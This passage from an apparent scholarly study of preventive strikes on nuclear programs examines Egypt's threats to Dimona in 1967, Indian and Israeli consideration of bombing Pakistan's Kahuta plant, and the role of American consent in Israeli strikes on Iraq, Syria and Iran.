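Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli chief of staff, worried that other governments would sympathize with a raid on Dimona. In 1965 he said that if Israel wanted to go to war over one, "an ultimatum from the entire world" might follow. That November he ordered a special intelligence effort, code-named Senator, to warn of Egyptian moves against the reactor, as Cohen recounts in the Wilson Center's *The 1967 Six-Day War*. In late 1966 Rabin cited Dimona's vulnerability as a reason to limit military action against Syria. The threat of a raid therefore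 restrained Israel somewhat but did not stop its nuclear program.

Egypt also tried to match Israel. According to the BESA Center's *Egypt's Nuclear Deal with Russia* (2018), Egypt had a military nuclear program from the early 1960s until Nasser's death in 1970. The Soviet Union helped it set up laboratories for treating irradiated fuel, and in 1965 Egypt invited bids for a 150-megawatt reactor on the Mediterranean coast.

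Egypt probably knew little about how far Israel's nuclear program had advanced. American experts visited Dimona every year, yet some US intelligence officials only suspected that Israel could separate plutonium. William Burr's study of the American record, summarized in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New Research Examines the Nuclear Dimensions of the 1967 Middle East War* (2019), found that these officials had no hard evidence.

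### The flights over Dimona

The crisis began on May 13, 1967, when the Soviet Union told Egypt, wrongly, that Israel had massed about 11 brigades to attack Syria. Nasser moved troops into the Sinai Peninsula, asked United Nations peacekeepers to leave the border and closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli ships.

On May 16 Israel received reports that Egyptian bombers were moving to Sinai, and Rabin warned his colleagues that Dimona might be the target. The next day two Egyptian MiG-21 fighters entered Israel from Jordan at high altitude and flew over the reactor. Israeli jets took off too late to intercept them. That night Eshkol and Rabin raised the air force's readiness, called up another armored brigade and strengthened the guard at Dimona. By the evening of May 19, the air force had permission to hit every Egyptian airfield in Sinai at once if Egypt attacked the reactor.

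On May 25 Israeli commanders thought an attack on Dimona and the air bases could come at any moment. Eshkol told his foreign minister in Washington by cable to ask the United States to declare that it would treat an attack on Israel as an attack on itself. The next day four more MiG-21s crossed the border while Israeli ministers were meeting, and two of them flew toward Dimona. Rabin told Eshkol privately that Israel had intercepted a "strange and worrisome transmission" about coordination between fighters and bombers. General Ezer Weizman expected an attack by at least 40 aircraft, perhaps that night.

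The historian Michael Oren, quoted in HuffPost, concludes that Israel's fear for the reactor did more to cause the war than Egypt's fear of the reactor. Cohen likewise thinks Dimona is essential to understanding why Israel reacted so seriously to the Egyptian troop movements. But on May 26 Eshkol still insisted on exhausting diplomacy, and Israel waited another ten days before going to war.

### The attack that Nasser canceled

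Israel had some reason for alarm. Cohen writes that, according to several Egyptian accounts, Egypt planned an air attack for the morning of May 27, with Israeli air bases and probably Dimona as the key targets. Field Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer, who ran the armed forces, devised the plan, which also included strikes on ports and cities, followed by an armored advance across the Negev. Accounts differ on whether Nasser withdrew an order already given or never approved the plan.

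He had just received two warnings. On May 26 the United States told him, on President Johnson's behalf, that such an attack would be "suicide". During the night the Soviet ambassador brought a stern message from Premier Alexei Kosygin against military action. American intelligence analysts did not believe Egypt was about to attack, but Washington passed on the warning anyway.

Working mostly from Arabic sources, however, Hassan Elbahtimy (2018) finds in *Missing the mark* that Egypt slid into the 1967 war through miscalculation and that nuclear concerns played only a minor role in its military planning. Egyptian officers studied a contingency plan for attacking Dimona but never carried it out.

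Cohen and Elbahtimy disagree less than it seems. Cohen relies mainly on Israeli records, which are good evidence of what Israelis feared, and he leaves open whether Dimona was a high-priority Egyptian target or "mostly an Israeli obsession". Elbahtimy has more evidence of Egyptian motives, but Egypt's archives are closed, so he depends heavily on memoirs and interviews from men who had taken part in a disastrous defeat and had reputations to protect.

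The list of targets supports Elbahtimy's view. Any air force opening a war against Israel would have attacked its air bases first, and the reactor's inclusion does not show that the war was about the reactor. Egyptian minutes of talks in Moscow on May 26 also support his view. Kosygin said that the peacekeepers had gone and Egypt controlled the strait, and asked what more it wanted. "Nothing," replied Egypt's defense minister, Shams Badran. He may have been hiding something from an ally who wanted calm, but if Egypt had been determined to destroy Dimona, this was a good opportunity to say so.

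Even if Nasser had let the attack go ahead, it would have been the opening of a general war, not a preventive strike in Prebeck's sense.

### Israel's improvised devices

On May 28 Munya Mardor, the head of Israel's weapons development authority, wrote in his diary that he had watched teams assembling and testing a "weapon system". Cohen concludes from this entry and later interviews that Israel put together two or three crude nuclear devices, using the handful of cores it had. He also thinks Eshkol was alluding to these devices when he told a parliamentary committee on May 26 about a certain weapon that other countries had in the hundreds and thousands.

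Yitzhak Ya'akov, the army colonel who was liaison to the nuclear project, told Cohen in 1999 that he had drafted a plan to explode one nuclear device over an empty part of eastern Sinai as a last resort if Israel faced destruction. He called the plan Shimshon, Hebrew for Samson. In an interview quoted by The National, he said of the enemy, "If you've got something you can scare him with, you scare him." He said his small team was ready on June 5.

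Ya'akov was recalling events from more than thirty years earlier, and he had already written a fictionalized version of them. Zvi Tzur, chief aide to Defense Minister Moshe Dayan, remembered a far more rudimentary capability and said Israel did not even have the option of a test then. Cohen agrees with Tzur that Israel's leaders were not seriously considering a demonstration and may not have been able to carry one out, but he still thinks Israel was able to improvise a nuclear explosive.

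Scholars disagree about whether Israel was a nuclear state in 1967. Avey (2019), in *Tempting Fate*, treats it as nuclear-armed from that year, though with limited means of delivery. Fuhrmann lists it among the targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons. Israel was probably still a non-nuclear state when Nasser canceled the attack, since Mardor saw the teams at work a day later. By June 5 it may just have become a nuclear state, with untested devices and only improvised arrangements for using them. Its status on either date matters little for deterrence, because Israel kept the work secret. Even American policymakers did not know of it, so Nasser almost certainly didn't either.

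The threat to Dimona may also have helped bring about the Israeli bomb that Nasser wanted to prevent. Cohen believes that Eshkol had been open to a political settlement that stopped short of a bomb, and even that Israel would have signed the NPT if the treaty had been ready in 1967 and the war had not come. This is speculation, but as far as he can determine, the project's leaders assembled the devices without a specific request from above because they found it unthinkable to do nothing while the country was in danger. Afterward, it was much harder for Israel to give the devices up. Israel was responding only to a threat, but Saddam Hussein reacted similarly to the actual raid on Osirak.

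### Did Moscow engineer the war?

In *Foxbats Over Dimona* (2007), the Israeli researchers Ginor and Remez argue that the Soviet Union provoked the 1967 war to destroy the Dimona reactor before Israel had working nuclear weapons.

According to a Soviet memorandum described by The Washington Times (2007), an Israeli adviser told the head of Israel's Communist Party in late 1965 that the country intended to build a bomb, and the news soon reached the Kremlin. Soviet leaders then allegedly planned to provoke Israel into attacking first, after which Soviet and Egyptian forces would strike back. On this reading, the false report about Israeli brigades was meant to provoke that attack. Behrens (2008), in *Exploring the Six Day War's Soviet Angle*, summarizes the rest of the alleged plan, in which Soviet strategic bombers and naval forces would bomb and invade Israel.

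Ginor and Remez rely largely on interviews with Soviet veterans and their memoirs. They claim that Soviet pilots flew over Dimona in the MiG-25, a new and very fast aircraft that NATO called the Foxbat. After their book appeared, the chief spokesman of the Russian air force confirmed this in writing. His statement is the best support they have for the flights, but he made it forty years later, and photographing the reactor would not by itself show that the Soviets planned to bomb it.

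Daigle (2009), reviewing Ginor and Remez's *Foxbats over Dimona*, finds the argument engaging but too circumstantial. To show that the flights over Dimona were Soviet, Ginor and Remez rely on a short biography of a Soviet pilot from a US Air Force website, while almost all the other evidence fits Egyptian MiG-21s. They also guess at the contents of a fully redacted American document because its date matched one of the flights. They reply that Soviet leaders did not put key decisions on paper. They may be right, but without written records their thesis is very hard to disprove.

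The official histories of the Israeli army and air force do not support the claim about Soviet pilots. Ami Gluska, who used Israeli military archives, also keeps to the traditional account of the war's origins, according to the Middle East Quarterly's *The Israeli Military and the Origins of the 1967 War* (2007). *Multipolar Nuclear Dynamics in the Middle East* (2008), a study released by the Pentagon, holds that Moscow had "absolutely no intention" of bombing the reactor. It says the Soviet naval buildup in the Mediterranean was planned before the war to counter the American fleet.

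The strongest evidence against the thesis that the Soviet Union deliberately instigated the 1967 war comes from Egypt's records of the Moscow talks of May 25–28. Elbahtimy uses these records, along with interviews, in *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War*. Kosygin told the Egyptians that they had already prevailed and should be satisfied. The Soviets were reluctant to supply the advanced anti-aircraft missiles Egypt wanted and planned to speed up other arms deliveries only in July and August. Vladimir Semyonov, a deputy foreign minister, privately pleaded with an Egyptian diplomat not to start a war. Ginor and Remez cite Semyonov as evidence that Soviet leaders left no record of their decisions.

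A plan that required Israel to fire first would explain why Kosygin advised Egypt to hold back, but not why he sent Eshkol a warning at about the same time, or why Moscow was so slow to supply air defenses to an ally that was supposed to absorb an Israeli attack. The closest thing to encouragement was Defense Minister Andrei Grechko's parting assurance to Badran that Soviet forces were not far away and could come to Egypt's aid, but they did not fight for Egypt when Israel attacked. Fuhrmann's suggestion that Egypt might have had Soviet help against Dimona therefore rests on weak evidence.

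### Why no strike came

Egypt's MiGs flew over Dimona twice and got away, so its aircraft could reach the reactor, but destroying it would have been harder. Iranian jets did little damage to Osirak in 1980, and the missiles Iraq fired toward Dimona in 1991 missed. An attack in late May 1967 would also have come too late to stop Israel from getting its first devices, because it already had the cores. However, there is little sign that these doubts decided whether Egypt attacked.

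Egypt's larger weakness was that it could not expect to win the war that a raid might start. Avey shows that one widely used index of national power, which puts Egypt's capabilities in 1967 at more than twice Israel's, is misleading. Israel's output per person was more than seven times Egypt's, and Israel could mobilize an army of similar size within two or three days. Amer treated the Egyptian forces as his private domain and valued loyalty above competence. He still wanted to attack, so evidently not all Egyptian leaders saw how weak Egypt was.

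The best explanation for why Egypt threatened Dimona for seven years without bombing it is that the reactor was a low priority. Nasser was fighting a war in Yemen and had a nuclear program of his own, and when he finally confronted Israel he did so over Syria, Sinai and the strait. American and Soviet warnings are the most likely reason the wider attack of May 27 was canceled. Nasser would have been fighting a stronger Israel, perhaps backed by the United States, after his own Soviet patron had told him not to start a war. This supports premise 2 if the Egyptian memoirs are right that he stopped an attack already ordered. It also supports the broader version of premise 3, fear of a wider war, but Israel's nuclear devices played no part in the decision. Israel's attack on June 5 then destroyed the aircraft Egypt would have needed to try again.

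## Indian and Israeli consideration of striking Pakistan's Kahuta plant

Unlike Egypt in 1967, India in the 1980s was stronger than the rival whose nuclear program it feared. It had beaten Pakistan in 1971, and the CIA's *Indian Reactions to Nuclear Developments in Pakistan* (1981) said Pakistan would need outside help to avoid another defeat. Pakistan also had no usable nuclear weapon, at least early in the decade. Indian leaders reportedly considered several times whether to bomb Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, in some accounts together with Israel, but they never did.

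### The plant and the date of Pakistan's first bomb

Kahuta, near Islamabad, housed the centrifuges that were to give Pakistan weapons-grade uranium, and Pakistan was also working on plants to separate plutonium. The CIA's analysts considered Kahuta more vulnerable to attack. They judged that the shock of nearby explosions would probably make the spinning centrifuges destroy themselves. Because Pakistan had so much trouble buying equipment abroad, it probably could not produce highly enriched uranium for several years afterward. No dangerous radioactive material would escape. Concrete shielding gave the plutonium plants more protection, though a raid would still stop work there for many months.

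Pakistan's dependence on foreign equipment made Kahuta an exception among centrifuge programs, closer to a single-site program like Iraq's.

Estimates of when Pakistan could have assembled a weapon vary widely. In 1981 the CIA thought deployable weapons unlikely before late 1983. In an August 1984 memo, described by Burr (2015) in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, the CIA estimated that Pakistan was at least two years from producing enough material for a weapon, although Indian leaders believed that it already had enough. Most scholars treat Pakistan as a covert nuclear power from 1990. The political scientist Christine Fair argues for a much earlier date, perhaps 1979, which is hard to reconcile with what the CIA believed about Pakistan's supply of uranium. Pakistan was therefore probably still non-nuclear in 1984, but by 1987 India could no longer be sure that it was.

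### How good the evidence is

| When | Reported plan | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Indian surprise attack late in the year | American intelligence from the time; a named scholar | Strong for a plan, none for a decision |
| 1982–84 | Joint Indian and Israeli raid | Later books and studies | Weak |
| 1984 | Indian attack | White House and CIA documents | Strong for American alarm, weak for Indian intent |
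| 1986–87 | Attack under Rajiv Gandhi, again with Israel | A later study | Weak |

### The plans of 1981

The idea of attacking Kahuta predates Israel's raid on Iraq, which became the model for such an attack. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports on a CIA memo dated April 17, 1981, seven weeks before the raid, about an official's warning to American lawmakers that India might attack Kahuta.

At that point India was preparing for a nuclear test instead, and had begun digging a shaft for it in the Thar Desert in February. According to the CIA, India did not intend to prevent Pakistan's first test but planned to explode a 40-kiloton device about a week after it.

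In June Israel used American F-16s to destroy Osirak, and days later the United States announced plans to sell the same aircraft to Pakistan. Indian officials had treated the F-16s and Pakistan's nuclear program as separate problems. They now feared that if India bombed Kahuta, Pakistan would use the F-16s to attack Indian nuclear facilities, and that India's air defenses could not reliably stop them.

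That same month the Indian air force, which had recently acquired Jaguar strike aircraft, studied an attack. W.P.S. Sidhu, the scholar who first reported the study in 1996, says it concluded that India could "attack and neutralise" Kahuta but that full-scale war might follow, according to Brookings India's *In 1981 Indian Air Force conducted feasibility study on attacking Kahuta*. The American estimate supports his account. It records that in July a senior Indian defense official said contingency plans existed for a surprise attack in late 1981, though nobody had decided to attack. India would reportedly use border skirmishes to justify the attack. Another official was considering whether to start a confrontation before the F-16s began to arrive.

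In 1981, Israel wanted to strike Osirak before the reactor became radioactive, while India would have had to strike Kahuta before Pakistan could hit back effectively.

The CIA's analysts thought that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi might order an attack within months if her concern about the F-16s grew. But they considered it more likely that she would wait one or two years for Pakistan to test a bomb, and then respond with an Indian test. Their assessment is good evidence of Indian planning, but it does not show that she came close to ordering an attack in 1981.

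### Israel's alleged part

Fuhrmann writes that Indira Gandhi in 1982 and 1984, and her son and successor Rajiv in 1986–87, sought to destroy Kahuta in a joint operation with Israel. According to a book by the journalists Adrian Levy and Catherine Scott-Clark, as summarized by Dawn, Indian officers traveled secretly to Israel in February 1983 to buy electronic equipment for jamming Kahuta's air defenses. They write that India later put its plan on hold, and Israel then offered to carry out the raid itself. Israeli jets would take off from Jamnagar, in the western state of Gujarat, and refuel at a base in northern India.

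An offer like this would have made practical sense because Pakistan is much farther from Israel than Iraq is, but the evidence for it is second-hand. The released parts of the American documents from 1981 and 1984 discuss an Indian attack at length without naming Israel as a partner, although long passages remain secret. The trip to buy jamming equipment, if it took place, is evidence of Indian planning and Israeli arms sales, but not of a joint raid.

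Pakistan's fears of an attack do not prove that India or Israel considered one. Mehmood (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement*, describes intelligence reports reaching Islamabad that India might attack alone, with Israel, or with Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Pakistan made a similar accusation against India and Israel just before its nuclear tests in May 1998. Both denied it, and the United States concluded that such an attack was unlikely.

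### The alarm of 1984

American documents show alarm in the summer and fall of 1984. In its August memo, the CIA called an Indian strike "a near-term possibility" and predicted that Pakistan would respond by attacking Indian nuclear facilities and that full-scale war would probably follow. According to IBTimes India, the CIA believed that only "some parts of the Indian government" saw the Pakistani threat as imminent.

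On August 31 President Reagan met his senior advisers to discuss Pakistan. Briefing papers in the Reagan Library mention signs that India might be preparing to strike. Intelligence agencies agreed that India would probably feel compelled to attack at some point, but departments disagreed about how soon. The options for supporting Pakistan included joint exercises, visits by American warships and radar aircraft deployments.

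The same papers show that Reagan's aides hoped information about a possible Indian attack would persuade Pakistan's ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, to accept international safeguards on his nuclear facilities. According to one memo, Zia's visitor would have to convince him "of the Indian threat". Washington therefore had a reason to make the threat sound serious to Pakistan. But the concern was more than a bargaining tactic. Reagan also told his own government, in the secret White House directive *U.S. Policy Towards India and Pakistan* (October 11, 1984), that he could not exclude an Indian strike, and he ordered contingency plans for one.

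In Burr's account, the warning to Zia of an Indian attack was in talking points for the American ambassador, Deane Hinton, although press reports have placed it in a letter from Reagan. Reagan's letter of September 12 dealt with uranium enrichment, which he wanted Zia to keep at or below 5 percent. The talking points described Indian military action as likely "at some point" and offered American help in deterring it as Pakistan moved toward safeguards. Burr could not establish whether Hinton made the offer. In November Pakistan's foreign secretary said that Hinton had mentioned a nuclear umbrella, an American promise to protect Pakistan with nuclear weapons, but Hinton denied having done so.

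The documents contain much less about India's intentions. Asianet Newsable, an Indian news site, found no sign in the CIA files it reviewed that a plan was still active in the weeks before Indira Gandhi's assassination on October 31. Fuhrmann reports that she approved a strike and that India canceled it at the last minute. That would be much stronger evidence for premise 2, but no released Indian record is known to confirm it.

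### Rajiv Gandhi and Brasstacks

In 1986 the Indian army began a huge exercise called Brasstacks, which caused a crisis with Pakistan that lasted into 1987. According to Fuhrmann, Rajiv Gandhi tried to arrange an attack on Kahuta during this period.

The claim is hard to reconcile with Rajiv's diplomacy. On December 17, 1985, he and Zia publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and from 1986 their officials negotiated a treaty on the subject. The promise does not refute the claim, because a government can negotiate while its officers plan an attack. But an attack would have broken a personal pledge made about a year earlier, and a claim that serious needs better evidence than a brief statement in a later study.

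### Why India held back

Indian officials were already worried about their own reactors in 1981, and in 1983 Pakistan made the threat explicit. At an IAEA meeting in Vienna that year, Munir Ahmad Khan, the head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission, told his Indian counterpart, Raja Ramanna, that if India attacked the nuclear sites around Islamabad, Pakistan would attack those in Mumbai. The obvious target was Trombay, the site of India's main nuclear research center. According to Levy and Scott-Clark, this warning led India to put its plan on hold. Their account of the conversation names the officials involved, which makes it more credible than the story of the Israeli offer, but the claim about the warning's effect is again second-hand.

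In an exchange of such raids, an attack on Kahuta would have released little radioactivity, while bombing working reactors at Trombay could have contaminated one of India's largest cities. Unlike Kahuta, Pakistan's plutonium plants could have contaminated the surrounding area if attacked once they were operating.

Pakistan's air defenses were a weaker restraint. During the 1980s, Pakistan built air bases near its nuclear sites, installed anti-aircraft guns and short-range missiles, and kept them on high alert. But the CIA concluded in a November 1984 assessment, quoted by Zee News, that Pakistan "could not blunt a massed Indian airstrike". An attack could have stopped Pakistan from producing nuclear weapons for several years. However, a massed airstrike would have looked more like the start of a war than a raid by eight aircraft would.

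Zia said publicly in September 1984 that an Indian attack would lead to a larger conflict. India could probably have won it, but the CIA had pointed to other dangers, including Chinese intervention and an oil embargo by Muslim countries. India also feared international condemnation.

The United States had itself considered attacking Kahuta in the 1970s, but by the 1980s it needed Pakistan to channel aid to the Afghan fighters opposing the Soviet army. The Reagan administration repeatedly warned Pakistan about its nuclear program but kept supplying it with arms. An Indian attack on Kahuta would therefore have been an attack on an American partner. The CIA expected that if India and Pakistan went to war, the United States would have to choose between intervening and watching Pakistan lose. The released documents show that Washington discussed ways to deter India, but they contain no American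 warning that stopped an Indian attack.

India's own nuclear ambitions may have mattered as much as any of these dangers. CIA analysts thought that if Indira Gandhi firmly opposed building an Indian bomb, she would probably destroy Pakistan's facilities before Pakistan could accumulate much bomb material. If she wanted nuclear weapons to counter China, attacking Pakistan would be less attractive, because India could deter Pakistan with the same weapons. India would also have more time to decide. Mehmood describes a related argument, made by Sidhu among others, that India tolerated Pakistan's program because it made India's own easier to justify abroad.

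India was also expected to wait for a Pakistani nuclear test before attacking, but Pakistan continued its program without testing until 1998, and India in effect accepted a Pakistani bomb. The CIA had foreseen in 1981 that Pakistan might delay a test while it accumulated material, which would force India to choose between accepting the bomb and attacking without a test as justification.

### The agreement of December 1988

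India and Pakistan needed three main rounds of talks to turn the 1985 promise into a treaty. Pakistan wanted regular contacts to oversee the agreement, but India suspected these would be used to introduce mutual inspections. Pakistan eventually gave in. The two countries' foreign secretaries signed the agreement in Islamabad on December 31, 1988, during a summit between Rajiv Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto, Pakistan's new prime minister.

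The *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), as published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, mainly requires each country to refrain from "undertaking, encouraging or participating in, directly or indirectly" any action meant to damage the other's nuclear installations. This would also forbid India to lend its bases to a third country for a raid. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of nuclear material, without distinguishing civilian from military sites.

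Each side must send the other the latitude and longitude of its installations every January 1. The only lists that have become public, from 1999, are too vague for an attacker to use for targeting. They give locations in degrees and minutes, without seconds, so by Mehmood's calculation a site could lie anywhere in an area of up to about 113 square kilometers. By his reading, each side may also leave out sites it wants to keep secret. The agreement provides for no inspections, so neither side can verify the other's list.

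India and Pakistan first exchanged lists of their nuclear sites in 1992. *India, Pak exchange list of nuke sites* reports their 35th consecutive exchange, on January 1, 2026. They continued the exchanges through several military crises, including the Kargil war of 1999. The Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) calls the exchange the only bilateral instrument they have carried out without fail.

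Neither India nor Pakistan is known to have attacked the other's nuclear sites since 1988, but their agreement not to do so may explain little of this restraint. Critics such as Toby Dalton argue that deterrence restrains both sides and that the lists of nuclear sites they exchange are symbolic. Mehmood replies that the agreement lowers the risk of accidental attacks and helped both militaries relax expensive air defenses. Some of his evidence is conjecture, since he presumes that both militaries program their weapons to avoid the listed sites. The agreement also came too late to explain why India held back in 1981 and 1984. It formalized an existing restraint, and it was easier to keep because each side could retaliate if the other broke it.

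In 1986, US National Security Council staff wanted to add a ban on making and testing nuclear weapons to India and Pakistan's promise not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The two countries kept that promise but continued to build nuclear weapons.

### Reactors as a deterrent before the bomb

India's restraint supports the broad version of premise 3, in which leaders hold back because they fear retaliation or a wider war. Both the Indian air force and the CIA thought an attack on Kahuta could succeed, so India probably did not hold back because it was unable to destroy the plant. Even before it had a nuclear bomb, Pakistan could threaten serious harm by bombing India's reactors with conventional weapons and releasing radioactive material. China's program in 1964 is a poor test of the premise because American officials doubted that they had found all the important sites.

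Having a reactor at home deters a state from attacking another's only if the target has aircraft or missiles that can reach it and seems willing to use them. Israel bombed Osirak even though it had its own reactor at Dimona, and Iraq, tied down by its war with Iran, did not retaliate. Pakistan met both conditions once it had F-16s, and Munir Khan's warning made clear that it might use them to retaliate.

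India's restraint may also have been less firm than it looks. The American agencies knew about Pakistan's threat to India's reactors and still thought in 1984 that India would probably attack eventually. If they were right about Indian thinking, the threat delayed a decision to strike, which gave Pakistan time to build a bomb.

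## The consent of a great power

In 1984, when India was considering an attack on Kahuta, American officials discussed how to deter it, and India held back. Israel bombed al-Kibar in 2007 after President Bush learned it was considering an attack and did not try to stop it. Contrasts like this suggest that smaller states carry out preventive strikes only when a great power allows them. If so, the target's power to retaliate may explain less of the record than stated in premise 3.

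### What counts as consent

A great power consents to another state's strike if, beforehand, it either explicitly approves the strike or tolerates it, meaning that it knows a strike is likely and chooses not to try to stop it.

Mild punishment afterward does not show that a great power consented to a strike, because a government that would have forbidden it may still see no point in breaking with an ally once the attack is over. A great power that joins a strike goes beyond consent, because it becomes an attacker itself. It may also join a strike that the smaller state began without permission.

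A great power's consent could affect almost every term in the decision rule. The great power can raise s, the share of the loss that a strike averts, by sharing intelligence or using weapons that the smaller state lacks. It can lower C, the direct burden, by continuing to supply arms and by vetoing sanctions in the Security Council. It can lower r × H, the expected harm from retaliation, by discouraging the target's patron from intervening.

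### Israel's raid on Iraq in 1981

Israel did not ask the United States for permission to bomb Osirak or tell it when the attack would come, but American officials had received plenty of warning. In *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility*, a cable sent two days after the raid, Lewis (1981) recounted his talks with Begin. On July 17, 1980, Begin had given him an emotional message for President Carter, asking Carter to stop further shipments of enriched uranium to Iraq. Lewis told Washington to expect some kind of Israeli action within six months, possibly an air strike. When he brought Begin a reassuring reply in August, Begin said that Israel did not intend to rely on promises.

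In late September 1980 the American embassy reported hints that Israel might use the Iran–Iraq War as cover for an attack. Lewis came to believe that Israel had planned a strike that fall and called it off when Iranian jets bombed the reactor first.

The United States came closest to objecting on December 17, 1980, when Lewis told Begin that "precipitate action" against Iraq's nuclear sites would badly damage the prospects for peace in the Middle East. He also said that American and Israeli experts basically agreed about the Iraqi program. He then asked Washington for authority to brief Begin every two or three months, because he thought the United States would otherwise lose what influence it had. But Carter had just lost the election, his White House had become reluctant to keep Begin informed, and the talks lapsed.

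Ronald Reagan's new administration seems to have known little of this history. Eight days after the raid, Feith and Allen (1981) summarized it for him in *Diplomatic Background to Israeli Raid on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor*. They told him that Carter's State Department had known Israel was determined to use force if diplomacy failed. They advised him to be careful about what he said in public, since Israel might otherwise embarrass him with "accurate contradictions".

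Begin may have taken Washington's silence for consent. The Wilson Center considers this likely because he thought the new administration was sympathetic to him, and Lewis also suspected that the lapse in the talks had contributed to the decision. But officials who had not heard of the plan could not have chosen to tolerate it. Israel also tried to hide the raid from the Americans. Its aircraft flew low enough to escape American radar planes based in Saudi Arabia, though they had to avoid Arab radar too, and Begin telephoned Lewis only after the pilots were home.

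### The punishment for Osirak

The United States punished Israel lightly, but Begin could not have been sure of that beforehand. Ephraim Evron, the Israeli ambassador in Washington, described the argument inside the administration in a cable of June 10 (Israeli Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Telegram from Washington embassy to Foreign Office*, 1981). Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had demanded an end to all military aid to Israel. Secretary of State Alexander Haig opposed him, and the president's advisers settled on delaying four F-16s. Haig promised that the United States would veto sanctions in the Security Council but said it would support a condemnation. Two days later Reagan approved Haig's plan to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment", as the University of Maryland's *The Osirak Air Raid* summarizes it.

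All 15 members of the UN Security Council, including the United States and the Soviet Union, voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)* on June 19, according to the council's voting record. The resolution strongly condemned Israel's attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter, called on Israel to place its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, and declared Iraq entitled to redress. It imposed no sanctions and provided no way to enforce these demands.

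The delay in delivering the aircraft was a political gesture. According to a memo released by the National Security Archive, American law required a suspension only if Israel had substantially violated its arms agreement, and nobody had determined that it had. Reagan was about to release the planes in mid-July when fighting in Lebanon escalated. Haig said the president now thought it inappropriate to send such weapons into that situation, JTA reported. By August 17, when Haig announced the end of the suspension, it covered 14 F-16s and two F-15s, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan allows delivery of fighters to Israel*. Israel had waited almost ten weeks for the first of them, but only about the first five weeks were a penalty for Osirak.

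The United States continued to protect Israel after the aircraft arrived. In September 1982, IAEA members rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials, and the American delegation walked out. The United States did not fully return to the agency until February 1983, as the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* recounts.

Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's reactor refutes the claim that smaller states strike only with a great power's consent, though Washington's attitude may still have mattered. Israel attacked with American aircraft, but the United States had lost much of its control over them once it delivered them. After the raid it could withhold further planes, but Israel had already destroyed the reactor.

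The United States had not approved the strike, but many Arabs assumed that it had helped, and a July intelligence assessment quoted by the Wilson Center concluded that the attack had hurt American interests. The raid came three days after Begin had met Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, who then had to deny that he was complicit. A great power that arms a smaller state may be blamed for that state's strikes even when it did not approve them, which gives it a reason to want a say in them.

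### Bush and Olmert in 2007

Israel told the United States about the Syrian reactor months before bombing it. According to The Jewish Chronicle, Elliott Abrams, then a deputy national security adviser, recalled in a memoir that only Vice President Dick Cheney thought the United States should bomb the site when the matter was discussed at a White House meeting on June 17, 2007. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice wanted to inform the IAEA, demand inspections and go to the Security Council if Syria refused. President Bush chose her plan, according to an article by Abrams summarized in Daily Alert's *Additional Resources*.

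Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had asked Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush writes in his memoir, quoted by Ynetnews, that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons program. Olmert called the American plan "very disturbing". According to Abrams in The Times of Israel's *Olmert struck Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007 immediately after Bush refused*, Olmert added that Israel would act if the United States did not, and that Bush would not want to know "where or when".

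The newspaper dates this call to the day of the strike, September 6, but Abrams's own article puts it on July 13. The earlier date is more credible because Abrams was present. If it is right, Bush had nearly eight weeks to tell Olmert not to attack, and there is no sign that he did. Bush denies giving Israel a green light and says Olmert never asked for one. Olmert called after the raid to say he had done what was necessary, and Bush thanked him.

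The United States tolerated Israel's strike on the Syrian reactor without approving of it, but it is less clear that this toleration made the strike possible. Mosaic's *The Lessons of Israel's Destruction of the Syrian Nuclear Reactor* (2019) argues that Bush moved from refusal to consent because Olmert was ready to act alone. If so, Israel would probably have bombed the reactor without American consent.

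Telling Washington in advance may still have spared Israel trouble afterward. *A Surprise Out of Zion?* (Bass 2015) compares four Israeli decisions to use force. Israel surprised the United States in 1956, when it invaded Egypt with Britain and France, and again in 1981. It consulted Washington at length before the 1967 war and the 2007 raid. Bass finds that consultation limited American anger but did not guarantee agreement.

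The comparison is suggestive, but the four cases differ in more than consultation. In 1956 Israel and its partners were trying to bring down Nasser, which Eisenhower feared would badly hurt the West in the Cold War. He would probably have been furious even with advance notice. In 2007 Israel bombed one building, and Syria denied that it had been a reactor, so Bush had little to be angry about.

### Iran: from restraint to joint attack

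For years, the United States discouraged Israel from attacking Iran. In 2008 Bush reportedly turned down Israeli requests for bunker-busting bombs and for permission to fly over Iraq, where American forces controlled the airspace. In 2012, while Israelis were openly debating an attack, American officials urged them to give diplomacy more time. Israel did not attack, but this is weak evidence that the American refusal stopped it, because Israel's own bombs could not reach the deepest Iranian plant and several of its security chiefs opposed a strike.

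In May 2025 President Trump said he had told Netanyahu that an attack on Iran would be inappropriate while talks were going well. When Israel attacked on June 13, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the operation unilateral and said the United States was not involved, but added that Israel had told Washington it considered the action necessary. Trump then said he had known everything in advance.

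These statements suggest that the United States at least tolerated the strike and perhaps privately approved of it. Both men also had reasons not to be fully truthful, since Rubio wanted to keep Iran from attacking American bases and Trump may have wanted a share of the credit.

The United States joined Israel's campaign against Iran nine days after it began. The BESA Center considers American participation vital because Israel needed the help and because it softened foreign reactions. Western governments said little, while Russia and China condemned the attack. Israel may have started the campaign expecting the United States to finish it by attacking Fordow, one of Iran's most important nuclear plants. If not, Israel was prepared to leave that plant standing.

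Permission was hardly an issue in 2026, because the United States attacked alongside Israel on the first day. It had begun a large military build-up in the region at the end of January, according to The Indian Express.

| Attack | US position beforehand | US response once it began |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | No consent; a warning against it six months earlier | Condemnation and a delay in aircraft deliveries |
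| Syria, 2007 | Toleration | None in public; Bush thanked Olmert |
| Iran, June 2025 | Toleration, perhaps approval | Joined after nine days |
| Iran, February 2026 | Joint attack | Took part from the start |

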